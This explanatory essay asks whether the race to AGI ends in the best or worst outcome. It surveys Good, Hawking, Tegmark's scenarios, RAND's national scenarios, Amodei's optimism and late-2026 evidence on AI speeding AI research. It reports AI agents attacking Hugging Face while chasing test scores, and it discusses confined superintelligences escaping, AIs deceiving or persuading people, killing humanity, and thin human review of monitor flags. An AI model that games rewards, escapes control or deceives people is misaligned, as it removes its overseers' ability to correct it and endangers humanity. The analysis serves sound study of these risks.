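# Could the race to AGI be the best or the worst event in human history, and what decides which?

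## What does the claim say, and what is the race?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A few companies, most of them American, are competing to build it first, and the United States and China are also competing over the technology. In 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that the rise of powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The idea is about fifty years older than his speech, and his statement contains more than one claim.

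### From Good to Tegmark

The mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, was perhaps the first to set out the argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

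Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. Even if each machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If the first generation adds 1 unit of ability and each later generation adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2. An explosion requires the gains to stay large or the time between them to shrink fast enough, and only measurement can settle whether either happens. Researchers in 2026 are trying to measure this, which nobody could do in 1965.

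Both of Hawking's extremes are already in Good's paper. Good opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He then writes, in the famous passage, that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends there, but the longer quotation on Bookmate includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later debate about AI risk is about that condition.

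Hawking spoke on 19 October 2016, at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he began with the premise that a computer can in principle achieve whatever a biological brain can, and so can exceed it. He named as benefits ending disease and poverty and repairing some of the damage industrialisation did to nature. He named as dangers autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, great disruption to the economy, and an AI with a will of its own that conflicts with ours. Only the last of these requires a machine that disobeys, since a weapon or a surveillance system can do terrible harm while doing exactly what its owner wants.

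A year later the cosmologist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, whose title refers to life that can redesign both its body and its mind. Tegmark thought the main danger was a mismatch between the goals of AI systems and those of people, which could cause harm without any malice. He also expanded Hawking's two outcomes into twelve scenarios, ranging from shared plenty to extinction, and asked readers which they would want.

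### Three claims in one sentence

Together, these writers claim that the stakes are extreme, that it is undecided whether the outcome will be good or bad, and that human choices affect which it will be. People often accept or reject all three claims at once, though any one could be false while the other two are true.

The claim about stakes fails if AI matters about as much as earlier technologies did, with large gains and disruptions that societies absorb over decades. Good's intelligence explosion would make the stakes extreme, but they could be extreme without it. Machines that matched people at most work but never improved themselves would still change who earns a living and who can command an army.

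Someone can agree that the stakes are this high and still think it is already settled whether the outcome will be good or bad. People who are sure that any superhuman AI would kill everyone think this, and so do people who are sure that more intelligence always makes things better. Hawking's statement that "we do not yet know which" it will be leaves open whether the outcome is already fixed, like a coin that has landed under a cup. Trying to steer the outcome makes sense only if it is unsettled as well as unknown.

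The claim about choice therefore needs its own support. Hawking implied it when he said success in creating AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", and he praised the new centre because he thought research could change the outcome. The best reason to doubt him is competition. If every developer believes a rival will go ahead regardless, each may have very little choice, even if all of them would prefer to go slower.

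Hawking's "either the best, or the worst" goes further than any of this because it leaves out the outcomes in between. A wonderful future and a terrible one can both be possible even if the outcome will probably fall somewhere between them. Tegmark's list includes futures that are hard to place at either extreme.

### Four terms

Definitions of AGI vary, so two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The definition above requires a single system that could stand in for a tax lawyer, a software engineer and a research chemist at their desks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses a looser definition, which requires only that automated systems outperform humans on most tasks.

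Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every domain. Chess programs are already that much better than grandmasters, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in physics, persuasion and military planning.

An AI system is aligned if its goals and conduct match what people intend. One failure of alignment occurred in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats the attack as an example of a wider tendency in such systems to put a good test score above what their designers wanted. Developers have no dependable way to train this out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research,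 describes alignment as unsolved and quotes leaders of the main companies who admit this. Even an aligned system is not necessarily good, since one that faithfully serves a tyrant matches what its user intends.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be one, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if billions of people lived under it.

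### The race in December 2026

The best-known contenders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. New models arrive every few weeks. In *AI #190*, thezvi recorded that Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta released Muse Wonder in October. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. Public releases lag behind the companies' internal models. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October and was using them internally before any release.

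OpenAI's stated aim is AGI that benefits all of humanity. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) added a nearer target, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, by March 2028. The company also wrote that AGI has to be democratically governed, and that rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, is not necessarily something it should pursue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, while his own company was speeding up. All of these developers also have a commercial motive to move fast. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself", which gives even a developer that would rather go slowly a reason to want to be first.

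President Donald Trump opposed the call to slow down, and his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Any lead American companies hold over China may be less secure than it looks. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an American AI system able to replace human researchers, and maybe the finished model too (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

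The race involves large sums of money. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, and listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher ran about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September, and that the heaviest users ran about $23,000 worth. If the median rate held every day, it would come to nearly $900,000 a year per researcher, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

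In 2016 Hawking's landmarks for what AI could do were self-driving cars and a computer that won at Go. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two organisations that specialise in Lean reviewed the code and said on 21 November that they were confident the proof was correct. Formal recognition will take longer, because the institute that offers a $1 million prize for the problem requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny, as ETV Bharat's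 *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

A single proof, even a spectacular one, is a poor guide to general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The second figure is about a sixth higher, and the two cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so they are better evidence of steady progress than of a sudden break.

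### How much AI research AI now does

Good's argument depends on machines that improve machines, and that work has begun. According to company figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase in November 2026. It also "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that AI agents do most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Machines now do much of the checking too. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. People still set the broad directions and decide which models to train and release.

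OpenAI's report of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and subtitled "The jagged frontier", tracked which tasks AI agents finish without help. According to Infobae, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They handled 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Most of the central ideas behind the company's newest model still came from people, though researchers who worked on its initial training credited conversations with an AI agent for some of their ideas.

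None of these figures measures whether AI is speeding up AI progress. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying that question and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR compared the rise in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025 with the rise before that date. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explain how much the estimate varies with the method.

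| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before October 2025 | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| METR's overall judgement of the plausible range | 1.3 to 3 times | Infobae |
| Different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4 times | Lorica |

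Some acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, but "twice as fast" is only a central guess. Outsiders can do little to refine it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR warned that the tests favour tasks with easily checked answers and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to the most dramatic number, a self-reported twelvefold gain in productivity among Anthropic's staff, because faster employees don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

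Forecasters have brought their dates forward considerably in response to this evidence. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. In November Lifland and colleagues, from the same group, forecast that a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

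METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues read it as implying that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Such a large surprise could mean that their model was wrong or that the measurement is, and much of the shift depends on which. The group's simple extrapolations, some of which use Anthropic's other data, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast does not depend on METR's figure alone. Someone who gives more weight to OpenAI's flatter result should still change their forecast less than the group did.

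In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely, agreed with the direction of the update and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones also reported the case made by sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who point out that recent gains came with huge investments of money and computing power that may not continue, and that AI's effects are harder to find in real-world data than in test scores.

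## What outcomes are possible?

The best-known list of outcomes is in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve "aftermath scenarios", his term for lasting states of the world after people have built superintelligence or ruled it out. Some continue the book's opening story, in which a team called the Omegas builds a superintelligent AI called Prometheus and uses it to take over the world. Some also include cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads (human minds copied into computers).

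Tegmark gives none of the scenarios on his list a probability, and he says that others are possible. People survive in nine of the twelve, but that doesn't make survival 75% likely.

The table sorts the scenarios by four questions. The answers about freedom are the most open to dispute, because several scenarios leave people free in some ways but not in others.

| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Do humans survive? | Who is in control? | Are humans free? |
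| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | Yes, at least for a time | The AIs, which own most of the wealth | Yes, within what they own |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | The AI | In private life, but not to govern themselves |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | People | Mostly |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | People, except over AI research | Yes, except to build a rival AI |
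| Protector god | Yes | Yes | The AI, in secret | They believe so |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Whoever controls the AI | Depends on the controllers |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AI | No one is left |
| Descendants | Yes | No | AIs | No one is left |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | The AI | No |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A surveillance state | No |
| Reversion | No | Yes, far fewer | People | Yes, but without modern technology |
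| Self-destruction | No | No | No one | No one is left |

Eight of the scenarios contain a superintelligence and four do not. Avoiding superintelligence does not guarantee survival or freedom: of those four, humanity dies out in the "self-destruction" scenario and lives under total surveillance in the "1984" scenario.

### Futures without superintelligence

Egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*. Robots make almost everything from free designs and recycled materials, so people have given up private property. The government pays everyone a generous monthly income, but limits it so that nobody can hoard land or goods. Scientists and artists work because they enjoy it. Willing residents have brain implants that connect them to a shared network, which can briefly disable the muscles of someone who seems about to commit a crime.

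Some residents would surely object to that last feature. Tegmark questions the treatment of the robots, which do nearly all the work and have no rights because people assume they aren't conscious. He also doubts that this society would last. The novel never explains why people with such advanced machines don't build a superintelligence, and its brain network might turn into one.

In the 1984 scenario, a global state prevents superintelligence by banning some AI research and watching everyone. People keep one another in check under rules that nobody can change, without a dictator. Official records no longer mention superintelligence, so most people don't know what they are missing. The few who want a more open society survive by keeping quiet.

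Tegmark thinks that only a worldwide totalitarian state could make humanity give up technology in general, because any country that kept it would grow rich and strong enough to defeat the rest. His example is the First Opium War, which China lost to Britain although the Chinese had invented gunpowder. The argument is weaker for superintelligence. Guns gave Britain an advantage because its soldiers could control them, but a country that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has a selfish reason not to build one, even without surveillance.

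In the reversion scenario, humanity returns to early medieval farming. The Omegas use Prometheus, a superintelligence, to spread an engineered disease that leaves about 100 million people alive and kills everyone who knows any science. Robots then demolish the cities and remove all traces of modern technology, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys the last robots along with Prometheus. The survivors don't object to the plan because they don't know about it and blame terrorists for the disease, but anyone who knew would object to the murder of more than 98% of humanity. The reversion lasts a little over a thousand years, after which people may rediscover technology, or an asteroid may kill them because they lack the technology to stop it.

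In the self-destruction scenario, humanity kills itself before it can build a superintelligence. Tegmark thinks the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war is probably higher than one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one such war in 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. This assumes the risk stays constant for all 10,000 years, which is more than a hundred times as long as nuclear weapons have existed. A nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, so Tegmark also considers deadlier possibilities, such as bombs designed to cover the planet in radioactive cobalt. In another example, two superpowers each build billions of tiny drones that kill anyone not wearing that country's electronic tag. If war breaks out, everyone dies because nobody wears both tags.

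### Futures with an AI guardian

A gatekeeper would make the egalitarian utopia stable. It is a superintelligence whose only goal is to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, while interfering as little as possible. It might begin by spreading the idea that people should govern themselves. If researchers still tried to build one, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories. Critics would complain that technology could never advance past a certain point, which might confine life to the Solar System. The gatekeeper also wouldn't step in if people caused terrible suffering or were about to drive themselves extinct.

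In a 2011 essay, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited AGI that would keep order temporarily while humanity works out how to make the Singularity, a runaway advance in AI, go well. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that could delay the Singularity or prevent it forever. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, the Nanny would also control humanity's robots.

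GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* lists further requirements, including that the Nanny hand over control to another AI at a set time and that it block any technology that would hinder it. These two requirements would conflict if the handover failed, because the Nanny would block whatever people built to remove it. The same page reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, the Nanny would give people little extra time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve most of them before they could build it.

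Tegmark compares the Nanny to his protector god, which secretly does much more than a gatekeeper. It might arrange for a future Hitler to die of a stroke, avert a nuclear war through what looks like luck, or give someone the idea for a useful invention while they sleep. People believe they control their own future, and many doubt that the AI exists. It allows some suffering that it could prevent, because preventing all of it would reveal its existence. It also keeps human technology well behind its own. People can't object to its rule if they don't know about it, but someone who discovered the truth might resent the deception more than the suffering.

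A zookeeper AI is less considerate. It keeps some people alive for roughly the same reason zoos keep pandas, and gives them food, safety and enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch, but they feel like captives. Tegmark also describes how good intentions could lead to this world. Designers tell an AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy, and it does everything they asked in a way hardly anyone would call a success. It houses the people in a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the planet for other purposes.

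### Futures without people

In the conquerors scenario, one or more AIs kill everyone. They might see people as a threat, partly because of humanity's nuclear weapons, or as a waste of resources. Tegmark expects that people wouldn't understand the method until too late. Similarly, no elephant could have foreseen guns or the ivory trade, and humans have driven eight of the eleven elephant species extinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have a pointless goal. In his deliberately silly example, an AI wants only to make paper clips and kills people to use their atoms.

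The descendants scenario also ends in human extinction, but gently. Every person receives a robot child that learns from them, adopts their values and makes them feel loved. A worldwide one-child policy gradually reduces the population, though falling birth rates might do that without one. The last people think they are the luckiest generation in history. Some would still object that the robots may have no inner life, or may only be pretending to share human values until nobody is left to stop them.

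Tegmark remarks that, over billions of years, the conqueror and descendant scenarios differ only in how the last few generations of people fare. That is true only if the AIs go on to do the same things in both. AIs that had truly adopted human values would create a very different future from AIs whose goal was to make paper clips, but the last human parents couldn't tell which kind they had raised.

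### Can property rights protect people from far abler owners?

In the libertarian utopia, many superintelligent AIs agree on a single rule, the protection of private property, and apply it to people as well. The AIs own enormous zones of factories and computers. In mixed zones, people live among robots, cyborgs and uploads. Most landowners there have sold a little land to the AIs for an income that will support their families forever. Other groups banned land sales to non-humans early on and now have their own zones, where life is much like today's but with little poverty and cures for most diseases.

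The AIs don't need people for anything, so it isn't obvious why they would go on respecting human property. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects them to respect people for having created them. Tegmark replies that machines may not feel gratitude, and that people use birth control without worrying about the genes that made them. A better argument is that it would be in the AIs' own interest, because they need property rules to deal with one another, and an AI that robbed people might make the others wonder who would be next. But the AIs could keep those rules among themselves without extending them to people, much as European settlers in North America generally respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

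Perfectly enforced property rights might not save people either, because a superhumanly persuasive AI can get them to sell their property. Parents might sell land to pay for a sick child's treatment, and voters in a human-only zone might be persuaded to lift the ban on sales. Humans could end up owning less and less of the world even if every seller was happy with the deal. Tegmark adds that comfortable, well-entertained people might have so few children that humanity would die out within a few millennia.

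Many residents would have reason to object long before then. The law protects only property, so people who have none could live in squalor or servitude. A vindictive person could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy for longer than any human body could endure. A ban on torture or a guaranteed income for everyone would help, but only if the AIs agreed to enforce it, and people couldn't make them.

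### Is comfort enough without self-rule?

In the benevolent dictator scenario, the Omegas find a way to make Prometheus want human society to flourish, and then give it control. It ends poverty and disease. It also divides Earth into sectors devoted to things like art, learning, wildlife, games and various religions, and people can move between them. Harming others, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence are crimes everywhere, and each sector adds its own rules. People who break a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent exile from that sector. Everyone wears a bracelet or an implant through which the AI can watch, sedate or execute them.

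Most people in this world approve of it, according to Tegmark. The rest resent the surveillance, the limits on family size or what goes on in other sectors, but they keep quiet because defying the AI would be suicidal. He also thinks many would find their lives pleasant but meaningless, because the AI has already made every discovery. That complaint seems overstated, since people still play chess although computers beat every grandmaster. Scientists who work to cure a disease would lose more, because the cure would already exist.

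The loss of self-rule is a more serious flaw. Residents can choose between sectors, but they can't get together and change the dictator's universal rules. A single voter today has almost no influence either, but millions of voters together sometimes remove a government that has made bad mistakes. If the AI's idea of human happiness were slightly wrong, nobody could correct it, and the mistake would last as long as the AI did.

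### Who controls an enslaved god?

In the enslaved god scenario, people confine a superintelligence, use its inventions to end disease and poverty, and stay in charge. This seems to combine the advantages of the other scenarios, and Tegmark believes that some AI researchers aim for it by default. Whether it is good depends on who controls the AI. They could share the benefits with everyone, or have themselves worshipped and use everyone else as slaves. Past tyrants depended on police and soldiers, who sometimes refused to carry out an atrocity. An automated security force would never refuse, so Tegmark thinks a tyrant who had one would be virtually impossible to overthrow. The builders' good intentions offer limited protection, because a government or a competitor might take the AI from them.

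Good controllers would also have to stay good for a very long time. A single leader can act quickly but may become corrupt, and every succession is risky. Leaders who are too open to outside influence may let the AI change their values, while those who are too closed can't learn from mistakes. Tegmark says the Catholic Church is the only organisation to have lasted two thousand years, and its critics accuse it of changing both too much and too little.

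Confining a superintelligence would also mean giving up much of what it could offer, because people could safely use only inventions that they understood and could build themselves. The AI might escape anyway. Even one whose goal was to help humanity would have a reason to escape, because its guards would slow it down. Tegmark compares it to an adult whom five-year-olds have locked up and told to help them flourish. The adult could do far more for the children from outside the cell.

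If the AI is conscious, keeping it captive may wrong it however well people live as a result. Bostrom's term for making a conscious AI suffer is "mind crime". Tegmark considers several ways to avoid it, and all of them have problems:

- Designers could make an AI that has no emotions or enjoys serving people. Nobody knows whether a highly intelligent machine with goals can be free of feelings, and most people would be appalled by a plan to breed humans who enjoyed slavery.
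- They could make an AI with no consciousness at all. That would require knowing what produces consciousness. If such an AI escaped and killed everyone, there might be nobody left anywhere to experience anything, which he calls arguably the worst scenario imaginable.
- They could let the AI spend most of its computing power on a virtual world of its own. It would then have a reason to break out and get more computing power.

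### RAND's eight scenarios

Tegmark says little about countries, which are the main subject of *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) sort possible futures by how many actors develop AGI and by what happens to the power of the United States and its rivals. They drafted the scenarios after reviewing earlier work, then tested and revised them through 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts.

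| What happens to national power | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US rivals gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| The United States and its rivals both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

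The United States dominates in The New '90s, and China does in Authoritarian Advantage. In The Corked Bottle, according to Geopolitic.ro (2025), the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, war stops development. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their impact and say these aren't predictions, so this list is no better a guide to probability than the 2017 one.

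The scenarios from Pavel and colleagues are more useful for asking what governments can change. Controls on the sale of advanced chips could keep AGI in a few hands, while a discovery that made training much cheaper could spread it widely. Each scenario also comes with its assumptions. The coalition of democracies succeeds only if the allies stay united, developers can make AGI reliable, and being first brings a lasting advantage. Pavel and colleagues are unsure about the last assumption, because a country that copied the leaders quickly might get most of the benefit.

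RAND's scenarios use a narrow measure of success. A future in which the United States gains power could still be bad for most Americans, for example if a handful of people in Washington controlled the AGI. RAND's scenarios also describe who comes out ahead when AGI arrives, while the twelve aftermath scenarios come from a chapter subtitled "The Next 10,000 Years". The New '90s could therefore be an early stage of the enslaved god, benevolent dictator or 1984 scenario.

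### What the 2017 list leaves out

In Cold War 2, the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, and neither dares to slow down. None of Tegmark's twelve scenarios matches this. Libertarian utopia has many superintelligences, but they are free, and no government commands them. Tegmark briefly considers rival superintelligences under human control but sets them aside as unstable, because he expects the stronger side to be tempted to attack first and the weaker side to cut corners on control in order to win. Even if he is right that such a standoff would be short, it could decide which of the twelve scenarios follows.

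The list also lacks a future in which AI stops improving before it reaches superintelligence. In the four scenarios without superintelligence, people ban it, forget how to make it, have no incentive to build it or die first. The five scenarios by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at the Centre for Future Generations, include one in which AI's abilities plateau and another in which power collects in a few companies. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, a review in *New Left Review*, complains that *Life 3.0* contains more about the Milky Way than about the role of AI in global capitalism. The complaint is fair for the twelve scenarios, since businesses hardly appear in them after the Omegas take over.

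Another omission is a slow loss of human influence. People could hand over jobs and decisions to AIs one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they had little say in anything. Libertarian utopia comes closest, with its gradual sale of land, but in that scenario the AIs are already in charge when the selling starts.

The twelve scenarios also differ in how long they could last, though the list presents all of them as endings. Tegmark himself says that libertarian utopia, egalitarian utopia, enslaved god and reversion could all break down or turn into something else. Among the scenarios with survivors, the most durable seem to be those where a single AI or state is strong enough to prevent any change. A gatekeeper takes away the least freedom of these, but people who regretted building one could never replace it.

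## How good is the best outcome, and how bad is the worst?

None of the scenarios so far includes a measure of how good or bad it would be. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the most concrete account of the good outcome. It covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

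### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei's main prediction is that such a system would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of progress in the field. The same small group of researchers often makes several of them, which suggests that talent is scarcer than money or equipment. Biologists had also known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general. He thinks millions of brilliant virtual biologists could make discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts they could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

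He expects this to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says some of the details will almost certainly be wrong.

Two of these predictions go further than the trends Amodei cites for them. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, but mostly because fewer people died young. Living to 150 would require slowing ageing, as he acknowledges. Nobody could confirm within ten years that a treatment lets people live that long, so researchers would need reliable early signs that it was working.

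He is less confident about poverty. In what he calls a dream scenario, the economies of developing countries grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. He puts the region's income at about $2,000 per person. Ten years of 20% growth would raise that to about $12,400, close to China's level, but five years would raise it only to about $5,000. Population growth would lower both figures. The East Asian economies he takes as his model grew by about 10% a year.

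Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy in the way he expects it to favour health. Better surveillance and propaganda could help dictators, so people could have every cure he lists and still live under a dictator.

Most of these predictions can't be tested yet, because Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites Amodei's essay but assumes much more: that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. This assumption adds no evidence that the medicine will work.

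### Could a wonderful future still fall far short?

Suppose everything Amodei hopes for happens and lasts. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a future like this in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) and call it common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

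Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a future this good might achieve only a tiny part of what is possible. They use a scale on which extinction is 0 and a "best feasible future" is 1, meaning a future that humanity would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. A future scores 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if above 0.9.

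If common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, the coin toss is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive. They add that taking the gamble might still be wrong, because it would put everyone else's life at risk.

The main reason given for the low score is that a single moral mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future, and the people living in it may not notice. For most of history, slavery and the subjugation of women didn't seem obviously wrong, sometimes even to the victims. A rich and free society could make a similar mistake about digital minds. If people own them as they own software today, most minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds can vote and their numbers grow faster than the human population, they will soon outvote people, which would be a disaster if human values are important in their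 own right.

A society could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. It might fill the universe with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friends and know nothing. Someone who thinks only experience matters would consider this close to ideal, while someone who also values friendship and knowledge would think almost everything had been wasted.

### Why five scores of 70% can make 17%

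Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, perhaps happiness, freedom, diversity, the treatment of digital minds and the use of resources, and a society achieves 70% of the best possible result on each. It would score 70% if value were the average of the five, but about 17% (0.7⁵) if the factors multiply. If they multiply, a zero on any factor would also make the future worthless, and the society would need about 87% on every factor to reach 50% overall, or about 98% to reach 90%.

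If a future's value is the product of five scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future achieves about 3% of the possible value. Even a future that beats three-quarters of the others achieves only 3.4%.

These low figures assume that the five scores are independent. But a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make good decisions about other things too. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the average would be one-sixth, more than five times as high. Multiplying the scores is also an assumption. It suits some cases, such as a person with a good job, close friends and severe depression, whose life may be no better than average. But it isn't obvious that a future with half as much diversity would be half as good.

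A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that life must be bleak in a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one. The hundred billion people in common-sense utopia would be just as happy if it scored 0.0001 on this scale.

### Five kinds of catastrophe

The worst end also includes several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the first three in this list. Tyranny and suffering need separate entries because either could occur while humanity survived and some people kept control.

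- Extinction means that every member of *Homo sapiens* is dead. A disease that killed 99% of people would still leave about 80 million alive.
- Irreversible collapse means that people survive but can never again build a civilisation with a worthwhile future. Recovery wouldn't have to restore today's institutions or technology.
- Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over the future and has no realistic way to regain it. People might still be rich and healthy, as they are under Tegmark's benevolent dictator.
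- Stable tyranny means that a few people rule everyone else and nobody can ever remove them.
- Astronomical suffering means suffering on a far greater scale than any in history, perhaps among digital minds that are cheap to copy. Researchers call the danger of such an outcome an s-risk.

Predicting extinction requires different evidence from predicting disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why no group would survive or adapt, since people live all over the world in very different conditions. Pointing to a terrible war or a worldwide financial collapse isn't enough. Disempowerment might happen without a disaster, since people could lose their influence gradually.

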